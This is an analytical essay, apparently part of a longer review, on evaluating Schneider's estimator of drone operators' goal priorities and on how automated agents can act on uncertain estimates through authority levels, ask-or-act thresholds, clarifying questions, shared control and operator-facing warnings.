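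The test may also make the stated goal look more useful than it would be in flight. Schneider copied the stated goal from the correct ranking, so it changed at the same moment as the operator's recorded top goal. A real operator would have to remember to update it, perhaps during an emergency.

### Two missed emergencies

The program missed one emergency because Schneider's features left out the status of the data link. When the aircraft lost that link in the third mission, the error rose sharply. The estimate improved afterward and was better than the operator-agreement range for most of the second half of the mission.

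A designer could fix this by adding the missing feature, and should do so before relying on the estimator, because the operator can't correct the onboard agents while the link is down.

The generator failure in the second mission is harder to explain. The features recorded it fully, but the error jumped and the program did not correct its estimate. One possible reason is a lack of examples. Seven operators flew that mission and at least one of those flights was in the test set, so the program had learned from at most six generator failures, all at the same stage of the same story. The operator could also reset the generator, so each failure was brief and supplied few of the training examples.

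Later in the same flight, the program's error fell from 0.45 to 0.2 over about five minutes in a single situation. Five minutes is acceptable while watching a compound, but knowing an operator's priorities is often most useful in the first minute after something goes wrong.

### Steady or responsive

An estimate that keeps changing while the situation is stable would need constant correction. Schneider considers the program stable because its divergence from the operator's ranking stayed exactly the same from one estimate to the next more than 80 percent of the time. That figure alone is little evidence that the estimates are useful, since a fixed list of priorities would be perfectly stable but no use to the operator.

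The program may even have changed its estimate too often. If the estimate changed at just under 20 percent of the steps, it changed about 470 times, or three times a minute, on flights where the operators gave only 28 rankings. An estimator that changes often in quiet periods can still miss an emergency.

Smoothing would reduce the unnecessary changes but slow the program's response. Suppose the program adopts a new ranking only after producing it three times in a row. It would ignore a false reading that lasted one or two estimates, but it would respond to every real change eight seconds later than before. A designer could exempt events such as a generator failure, so that the program responds to them immediately.

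To choose a good compromise, researchers need to measure how often the estimate changes when the operator's priorities haven't, and how long it takes to respond when they have. Schneider's data are not precise enough for the second measurement, because Schneider labeled the correct ranking as changing at the boundary between periods. If operators keep their old priorities for a while after a disturbance, as Bratman's account of planning suggests they might, the test would penalize a program for correctly waiting to change its estimate.

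### A consensus can beat the same baseline

The main weakness of the operator-agreement baseline is that a program can beat it without learning anything about the situation. Suppose three operators rank three goals as ABC, BAC and ACB. The first ranking has a divergence of 0.5 from each of the others, which have a divergence of 1 from each other, so the average divergence between operators is 2/3. A program that always answers ABC, whatever happens in the mission, has a divergence of 0 from the first operator and 0.5 from each of the other two. Its average divergence is 1/3, half the average between operators.

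This comparison is slightly too generous, because each operator's own ranking helped to determine the consensus. A fairer version predicts each operator's ranking from the other two:

| Prediction | Error for ABC | Error for BAC | Error for ACB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another operator's ranking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Consensus of the other two | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Consensus of all three | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

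When the other two operators leave a pair of goals tied, the table gives the average error from breaking the tie at random. Even the fairer consensus has a lower average error than another operator's ranking. An estimator with an average error of 0.6 would therefore do better than another operator's ranking but worse than the combined answers of the operator's colleagues.

The same thing happens elsewhere in machine learning. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two people who sorted items into two classes using the same rule but made random errors. A model trained on their combined answers agreed with them more closely (0.67 on a common measure of accuracy) than they agreed with each other (0.58), because it averaged out their errors. Schneider's random forest also merges rankings from several operators,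 so some of its advantage over the baseline may come from this averaging.

The baseline also becomes easier to beat when operators disagree more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with 14 studies in which people labeled texts. In the half of the studies where people agreed more with one another, their agreement averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest language model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other half, people's agreement was 0.28. The same models all exceeded that, even though their agreement with people was only 0.29 to 0.44. An estimator could similarly score "better than the range" in a confusing emergency while being wrong about most of what the operator wanted.

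In the dissertation, Schneider compares the program with the 0.4 threshold and with the spread among operators, but reports no comparison with a consensus ranking. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Schneider again claims to beat a baseline "derived by observing the variability among operators", but doesn't mention a consensus ranking there either. The claim may be correct as stated, but it doesn't establish that the program learned to interpret the situation.

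Researchers could check this without flying new missions. They would compare the estimator with two kinds of consensus ranking of the goals, both calculated without data from the operator being tested. The first is a single ranking for all situations. It might do fairly well, since some goals nearly always ranked high in the drone study and others low, and an estimator that can't beat it isn't worth having. The second is a separate ranking for each situation, which is a harder standard because somebody has to tell the computer which situation the operator is in. An estimator that comes close to this standard has inferred the situation from the data, and one that beats it has probably learned something about the individual operator.

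Neuroscientists use a similar method to judge how well a model could do when people's brains respond differently. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a "noise ceiling" with two limits. The upper limit is the performance of the best single answer for everyone, and the lower limit comes from predicting each person from the others. In the three-operator example, these limits correspond to average errors of 0.33 and 0.50. No single ranking for all operators can have an average error below 0.33, so a designer who reaches that point should stop improving the estimate for the role and consider adjusting it for individuals.

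Predicting a person's answers better than the average of other people's answers does can be difficult. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a language model predicted how 1,567 people would answer questions. Its predictions correlated with each person's answers at 0.350 on average, while the average of everyone else's answers correlated at 0.415.

When researchers test a consensus against a person's judgment, they also have to leave that judgment out of the consensus, or the consensus will look too accurate. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compares a personalized model with the majority view of three people who judged the same chatbot responses. On harmlessness, the majority matched individuals' own judgments about 80 percent of the time, and the model matched them only 49 percent of the time. But each person's judgment counted toward the majority, so the majority would have matched at least two-thirds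 of the judgments even if people had answered at random.

### How much five flights can prove

The 2,353 estimates are much weaker evidence than 2,353 independent ones would be because, as in the training data, most are nearly identical to their neighbors. If they were independent, the 16.4 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Counting each of the 28 rankings once gives a margin of about 14 points, which is more than the difference between 16.4 percent and the expected 25. Even that margin is too small, because the 28 rankings came from only five flights. Removing just one flight lowered the median error from 0.5 to 0.4.

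Schneider also used these flights to choose the best of five versions, so the chosen version's score will tend to be a little better than it would be on new flights.

The test flights also weren't very new to the program. Schneider divided the data by flight, so the program could learn from an operator's other missions and from other operators flying the same mission. This is a reasonable test for a squadron that will keep the same crews and fly similar missions. It provides little evidence about new operators, especially since the best version relied heavily on knowing who the operator was.

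Programs that predict personal preferences can lose much of their advantage over guessing for people who weren't in their training data. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tests a program on pairs of images that different users ranked in opposite orders. The program predicted the user's preference correctly 61.4 percent of the time for users in its training data and 55.2 percent for new users. Guessing would be right half the time, so the program's advantage shrank by more than half.

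An estimator can do even worse on a kind of work it wasn't trained on. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes a program that estimates how much effort an operator is putting into speaking. When the researchers trained it on people who supervised robots and tested it on people who worked alongside them, or the reverse, its estimates barely correlated with the operators' workload (0.065 or less).

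### What a convincing test needs

Researchers could test the program better by training it on data from six of the seven operators, testing it on the seventh, and repeating this for each operator. They would then report each operator's result separately, because the average could be good even if the program almost never worked for one of them.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one person at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. If the model does at least about as well as most of the people, researchers can justify using it in their place. The test suits estimates of what operators in a given role generally intend, but not estimates of what a particular operator intends. Calderon and colleagues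 prove that always giving the majority's answer, or the average for numerical answers, earns a perfect score, so a program could pass without being able to recognize an operator who differs from the group.

These tests also need more data than the drone study has. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for cases where different people judge different items, and found that about 100 items are often enough, whereas Schneider could compare operators at only 19 points. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test unless people's agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance, because below that there is little shared judgment for a program to match.

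Researchers should leave out situations as well. They could train the program on two missions and test it on the third, or remove every generator failure from the training data and then find out how the program handles one. Rare events need their own results, since a one-minute emergency would hardly affect an average over a 40-minute flight. They also need enough repetitions. If an estimator handles five emergencies correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. After 30 successes in a row, the limit falls to about 10 percent. (Both figures use 95 percent confidence and assume that the emergencies are independent.)

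The program should also report how confident it is, which Schneider's tests didn't measure. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the goals it gives an 80 percent chance of being the operator's top priority turn out to be so. If only half of them are, the program is overconfident. But a calibrated program can still be uninformative. If operators put custody of the target first in 30 percent of situations, a program that always gives custody a 30 percent chance is calibrated but doesn't help identify those situations. Researchers also need to check that the program is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and that its confidence falls when it encounters something unfamiliar.

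Finally, researchers need to test whether the estimate improves the team's work, which the drone study couldn't show. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests this directly for an agent that infers its partner's strategy. In an experiment with 119 people, teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. Participants also rated it higher than one of those agents on trust and on how fluent its teamwork was.

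A similar experiment with drone operators could compare three sets of agents that differ only in the ranking they receive: a fixed consensus, the program's estimate, or the ranking the operator has just given. Researchers could measure how often the crew loses its target, how much fuel it uses and how often the operator has to correct an agent. The operator's own ranking is the best an estimator could supply. If agents with that ranking perform no better than agents with the fixed consensus, a more accurate estimator won't help, and designers should improve the list of goals or how the agents use it. If the operator's ranking helps a lot and the estimate provides most of that benefit, the estimator is useful even if its divergence looks high.

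## Acting on an uncertain estimate

Even a good estimator will sometimes be wrong about what the operator wants, so agents need a way to decide how far to rely on an estimate. Suppose an autopilot estimates a 70 percent chance that the crew wants to save fuel and a 30 percent chance that it wants to be ready to maneuver. The autopilot can act on the more likely goal and slow down, ask the pilot, or display both speeds and let the pilot pick one. It can also share control by slowing the aircraft gently and giving way if the pilot pushes the throttle, or keep its present speed until the crew's intent is clearer.

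An agent's authority limits which of these it may choose. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven levels:

| Authority | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting back |
| Inform | Decide and act, then tell the operator, who can't override it |
| Override | Decide and act unless the operator steps in |
| Approval | Make a plan, but wait for the operator to approve it |
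| Recommend | Suggest plans; the operator chooses one and decides who carries it out |
| Monitor | Comment on the operator's own plan |
| None | Nothing, because the operator keeps the whole task |

Authority can differ between parts of one task. In one of Miller's examples, an agent has full authority to fly to a target but can only recommend how to photograph it. Miller also points out that operators with the power to override may not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in may make the system unstable.

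### When to ask and when to act

Within its authority, an agent should weigh its confidence against the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right action is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 40. Asking takes up some of the operator's attention, which costs 3, and always leads to the right action. If *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, then:

value of acting = 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

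value of asking = 10 − 3 = 7

Acting is better than asking only if 50*p* − 40 is greater than 7, or *p* is above 0.94. If the link to the operator is down, the agent can't ask, so it compares acting with doing nothing, which is worth 0. Acting is then better if *p* is above 0.80.

| Probability that the guess is right | Value of acting | Best choice if the agent can ask | Best choice if the link is down |
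|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −5 | Ask | Do nothing |
| 0.85 | 2.5 | Ask | Act |
| 0.90 | 5 | Ask | Act |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | Act | Act |

The same reasoning gives a general rule for when acting beats asking:

*p* > 1 − (cost of asking) / (value of a right action + cost of a wrong one)

An emergency changes several of these numbers. If the operator is so busy that asking a question carries a penalty of 8, the threshold falls to 0.84. But if a wrong action also carries a penalty of 400, the threshold rises to 0.98. Doing nothing may also be harmful, since an aircraft that keeps its course may be flying toward a threat. If the penalty for doing nothing is 15 and the agent can't ask, acting is better whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong.

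Agreement among operators lets an agent stop asking sooner. In the earlier Bayesian example, the agent passes the 0.94 threshold after one observation if nine in ten operators agree, but needs four if they are evenly split. When the link is down, nine-in-ten agreement is enough to justify acting before any observation.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. An agent that reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time will act and gain nothing on average, whereas asking would have gained 7. Schneider's estimator would need a calibrated measure of confidence before designers could use a threshold.

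The agent also needs the probability that its *action* is right, which can be much higher than the probability that it has the whole ranking right. If it can't tell whether the pilot ranks fuel second or third, but would fly at the same speed either way, it shouldn't ask, because the answer wouldn't change what it does. When several agents need the answer, one question is enough if they share a ranking, as in Schneider's design.

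Offering a choice can be better than asking an open question. Suppose the agent gives one action a probability of 0.60 and another 0.35, and glancing at the two lowers the value of the result by only 1. If one of them is right, the result is worth 9. If neither is, the pilot can reject both and explain what they want, which takes off a further 3 and leaves 6. The average is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 6 = 8.85, compared with 7 from asking outright. But a hurried pilot may pick one of the two even when neither is right, which gives a result of −41. The average then falls to 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 41 = 6.5, worse than asking outright. Designers should therefore make "neither" as easy to select as the suggestions.

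### Helicopter crews who could correct the estimate

An agent can act on much weaker evidence when its mistakes are easy to undo. If the penalty for a wrong action is only 2, because the operator can reverse it by pressing a button, acting is better than asking when the probability that the agent has inferred the operator's intent correctly is above 0.75.

Most mistakes by the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate were probably of this kind, because in its simulator tests it used its estimate of the crew's tasks to rearrange their displays. The crew could check and correct this estimate with four buttons, which showed the general mission context and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. Miller describes the buttons as new, since crews of earlier systems such as the Pilot's Associate had no comparable way to see and change the estimate.

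Eight Army pilots tested the system in 1998, in four crews of two. They trained for about two weeks, averaging 10.8 hours in the simulator and 13.9 in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They flew half of these with the associate and half without it, using the same advanced sensors and targeting equipment in both conditions.

The test version estimated intent for only one task, responding to unexpected contact with an enemy. On a five-point scale, pilots gave it an average of 4.15 for recognizing this task when it should, where 4 meant "frequently". They also reported that it sometimes switched to the task when they meant to fly past the threat, and these false alarms averaged 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The pilots still rated the buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness. They could have turned off any of the automatic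 display changes, but all eight left everything on during the full missions.

Pilots also reported less workload with the associate (46 points) than without it (57 points). Miller concludes that pilots can accept an associate that tracks intent imperfectly, and suggests that the associate's predictable behavior and the buttons may have made them more tolerant.

That conclusion about acceptance is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the intent estimate helped. Much of the lower workload could have come from the associate's six planners, which handled jobs such as choosing routes and managing sensors. Nobody flew a version without the buttons, so the test can't show whether the buttons made the difference. The results are also only the opinions of eight people, because Miller was still analyzing the performance data.

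The tolerance might not extend to more serious mistakes. A pilot who loses some navigation symbols for a few seconds can press a button and carry on, but a pilot whose aircraft climbs into view of an enemy can't undo it. The full design would have let the associate take over some tasks. For example, pilots could have decided in advance whether it could send a report about the enemy by itself or only with the copilot's approval. The simulation didn't include this because of a lack of time and money.

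### Plays, and what they leave open

Much like a football play, each play that Miller later proposed specifies a goal and a set of acceptable ways to reach it. In Miller's example, an operator calls "Overfly target", and a planning program picks an aircraft, works out a route and takes the pictures. The operator can also give more detailed commands, down to individual waypoints, or add constraints on the plan.

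*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports three experiments on a simple version of this idea. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used plays, set waypoints by hand, or had both available. The flexible interface, which offered both, improved performance. Having both matters because designers can't write a play for every situation. When no play fits, the operator has to direct the robots by hand, perhaps after long periods without practice.

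"Overfly target" illustrates Schneider's reply to Miller, because it doesn't specify whether to arrive quickly or quietly. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte describe a way of giving tasks to drones that also allows such omissions. A pilot has to name an action and a target, but constraints are optional. If the pilot doesn't specify the camera's downward angle, the system can choose it.

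Miller's approach lets the operator state what the automation would otherwise have to guess. The same paper compares telling an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday" with a longer order that specifies the cheapest booking site, a nonstop flight if possible, a car and a hotel. The longer order is safer with a new assistant. After a year together, the assistant would already know most of these details, and the traveler would probably find it tedious to repeat them.

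The disagreement is therefore mainly about which details the operator should have to state. An agent can reasonably infer the details that nearly every trained operator would want, and let the operator add a constraint when the day's priorities are unusual. This works only if the operator can see what the agent has assumed, because otherwise they won't know when they need to add a constraint.

### Clarifying an ambiguous request

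An agent can also ask about details missing from an order. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a robot to put down a glass of water. A person would look for a table or another safe place and ask only if there was no obvious one. The robot should do the same, instead of dropping the glass or asking every time where to put it.

Language-model agents face this problem whenever a user's request leaves something out. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software bugs and had agents try to fix the bugs. Some agents could question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents fixed more bugs when they asked questions, but they tended not to ask unless the instructions encouraged it. Even then, they had trouble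 distinguishing incomplete requests from complete ones. Models have become much more capable since then, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often current agents make this mistake.

A test should include complete requests as well as incomplete ones. An agent that asks about everything would never miss an ambiguity, but it would also interrupt operators whose requests were already clear. Researchers should count the unnecessary questions and check whether the answers to the other questions changed what the agent did.

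An agent doesn't need to ask about every detail an operator leaves out. Anyone who asks the battery-dismantling system of Erdogan and colleagues for one cell will also want the screws and cables in the way removed, so asking about them would waste time. But if the robots could work quickly and risk scratching the cell, or slowly and keep it intact, operators might well differ, and the agent should ask unless it has good evidence of what this operator prefers.

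A useful question for a drone crew would be short and specific. For example, the automation could ask the pilot to choose between two conflicting actions: "Should I arrive on time or stay out of radar range?" Asking the pilot to rank nine goals would give the estimator more information, but the pilot would need far longer to answer. Crews can answer the longer question before takeoff, when they have more time.

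### Sharing control according to confidence

Asking and acting are separate choices, but an agent can also move gradually from one person's control toward its own. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, by researchers working at Amazon, tests this with a robot arm. The program gives each object a probability of being the one the person wants. It then calculates the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and divides by the largest possible value so that the result *H* runs from 0 to 1. The arm's movement minimizes a total cost, which in simplified form is:

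*H* × (distance from where the person is steering) + (1 − *H*) × (average distance from the possible objects, weighted by probability)

*H* is 1 when all the objects are equally likely, which gives the person full control, and 0 when the program assigns one object a probability of 1, in which case the arm moves to that object by itself. With six objects, one with a probability of 0.90 and the others with 0.02 each, *H* is about 0.27, so the program's estimate has a weight of 0.73.

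Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items from a box in a set order, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. Each person also tried two earlier methods. In one, the program helped steer the arm toward all the objects at once, depending on their distance. In the other, the person steered until the arm was close to a target given to the program in advance.

| Average result | Help based on confidence | Help near a known target | Help toward all nearby objects |
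|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 24.7 seconds |
| Distance the arm traveled | 0.47 meters | 0.84 meters | 2.37 meters |
| Amount of joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The program took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90 percent confidence about an object. Its average share of control was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the method that helped only near a known target, but participants felt about as much in control with both. People may be willing to give up much of the steering if the arm goes where they want.

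The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using entropy, because the new method also started helping earlier and used the person's gaze. The researchers plan further tests to find out how much gaze contributes. The task also involved only a few visible objects, and a brief movement in the wrong direction did little harm.

Weighting by entropy can also give the program too much control. Suppose the program has narrowed six objects to two, each with a probability of 0.5. *H* is log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39, so the estimate has a weight of 0.61 even though the best guess is as likely to be wrong as right. The cost function would pull the arm toward a point between the two objects. This does little harm if they are side by side, since the arm has to go that way anyway and the person can make the final choice.

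A compromise between priorities could be much worse. If a drone crew wants either to fly slowly and stay quiet or to fly fast and be ready to maneuver, a medium speed might achieve neither. Entropy also doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. An agent could use entropy to decide how firmly to assist with a gradual movement, but it should choose between distinct plans by comparing their probable results, as in the ask-or-act calculation.

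### Advice in the operator's own style

An agent that only recommends actions can't force its mistakes on operators, but its advice is useless if they routinely reject it. Researchers have tested whether air traffic controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving conflicts between aircraft.

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice that either matched their own style or differed from it. The matching advice was a replay of each controller's own earlier solutions, which the study hid by disguising the traffic scenes. Controllers accepted the matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. Westin and colleagues report in a follow-up that controllers still rejected it in 25 percent of cases.

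This limits what an estimator can achieve by copying an operator's past choices. If acceptance meant that an action was right, a perfect copy would be right 75 percent of the time, which is too seldom to justify acting without permission under the assumptions of the earlier example. Some of these rejections may reflect inconsistency, since controllers often choose different commands when they face the same conflict twice. Others may reflect distrust of automation, since the controllers believed a machine had produced the advice.

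The follow-up used the five experienced controllers and nine trainees from the repeated-conflict experiment. The non-matching advice was a different but acceptable solution in a colleague's style, so the study tested whether advice based on someone else in the role could replace advice based on the individual. Matching the advice to the individual made only a small difference in the simulator. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports that the trainees accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not significant, and nine people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The experienced controllers also saw some advice labeled as a controller's and some as a machine's, and their questionnaires showed that they viewed the human source more favorably.

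In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used a larger experiment to compare advice for the individual with advice for the group. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, then received advice in 18 runs four to six weeks later. Some of the advice matched the controller's own preferences, some matched the group's, and some came from a program that tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours, regardless of preferences.

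The type of advice affected how readily controllers accepted it and how much they agreed with it. Controllers responded better to the optimized advice when it aimed for about the same distance between aircraft as they preferred. This is useful for an agent that estimates priorities, because the preferred distance reflects how a controller weighs extra room against a longer route. If the agent leaves as much room as the controller wants, it may not need to copy every turn the controller would make.

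The researchers also found that 36 solutions per person were too few to train a separate machine-learning model for each working controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in each person's repeated solutions. The group model was easier to build because the group as a whole had supplied enough data to train one. An earlier project had trained personal models for 12 novices and found that they predicted people's choices better than group models did, especially for people who were consistent.

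A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the advice is good. A controller with a bad habit may readily accept advice that matches it, and an agent that learned from those decisions would reinforce the habit.

### When the operator's priorities are wrong

An accurate estimate of the operator's intent can still lead to a bad result. Suppose a pilot who has missed a message about a missile site ahead ranks time on station first and flies slowly. Schneider's model would output this ranking without evaluating whether it was sound, and the autopilot and route planner would both help the aircraft fly slowly toward the missiles.

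Schneider chose this design because real operations are messy, which makes it hard for a program to judge whether a ranking suits the situation. An unusual ranking may be a mistake, or the pilot may have information that the program lacks. The estimator was also trained on operators' rankings, so it can detect that a pilot's ranking differs from colleagues' rankings but has no independent standard for which is right. If it silently replaced the pilot's ranking with a better one, the display would no longer show what the pilot wanted. The pilot might then try to correct the display, and the program would learn incorrectly from that change.

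The main argument for a warning is that the agents may have information the operator lacks. Schneider expects agents in complex, networked operations to know at least as much about their surroundings as the operators do, and possibly more than an operator can keep in mind. A shared ranking also spreads one person's mistake to every agent. In a human crew, the sensor operator would probably warn the pilot about the missile site before helping the pilot fly toward it.

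Dudek and Schulte propose that a drone's agent check each task as the pilot enters it, suggest alternatives if the task isn't feasible, and report any conflict with the mission's objectives. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, go further with a helicopter associate that acts like an extra crew member. It estimates the crew's workload and current and future tasks, then chooses how to intervene, which can change how the crew and the automation divide the work.

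A busy crew would soon learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. Suppose an operator's priorities are unsuitable in 20 of 1,000 situations. A program that detects 90 percent of these will give 18 useful warnings. If it also warns in 5 percent of the other 980 situations, it will give 49 false ones, and only 27 percent of its warnings will be right.

A system can report its estimate of the operator's priorities unaltered and still warn the operator if separate programs do the two jobs. Suppose the estimator reports that a pilot ranks time on station first. A second program would check whether that ranking conflicts with an important fact, such as an unread message or a new threat on the route. If it does, the program should state the fact, for example "Missile site reported 15 kilometers ahead", instead of telling the pilot that their priorities are wrong. The pilot can confirm a specific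 fact much faster than a general criticism. If the pilot has a good reason to continue, the agents should keep using the pilot's ranking.

This leaves the final decision with the operator, as Schneider recommends and as Barnes and colleagues do too. In Schneider's design, the operator can set the rank of any goal. Barnes and colleagues describe a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge. The operator can make timeliness more important and let the agent produce a new plan, or suggest sending a drone and have the agent work out the consequences.

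The operator's final say has limits, such as hard constraints. Barnes and colleagues also allow an agent to take the initiative when the operator is overloaded and return it afterward, or to shoot down an incoming missile once the time for a human decision has run out. An agent that has lost its link to the operator may also have to act without a human decision. The operator and the designers should therefore agree before the mission which actions the agent may take alone, how confident it must be, and what it should do if it isn't confident enough.
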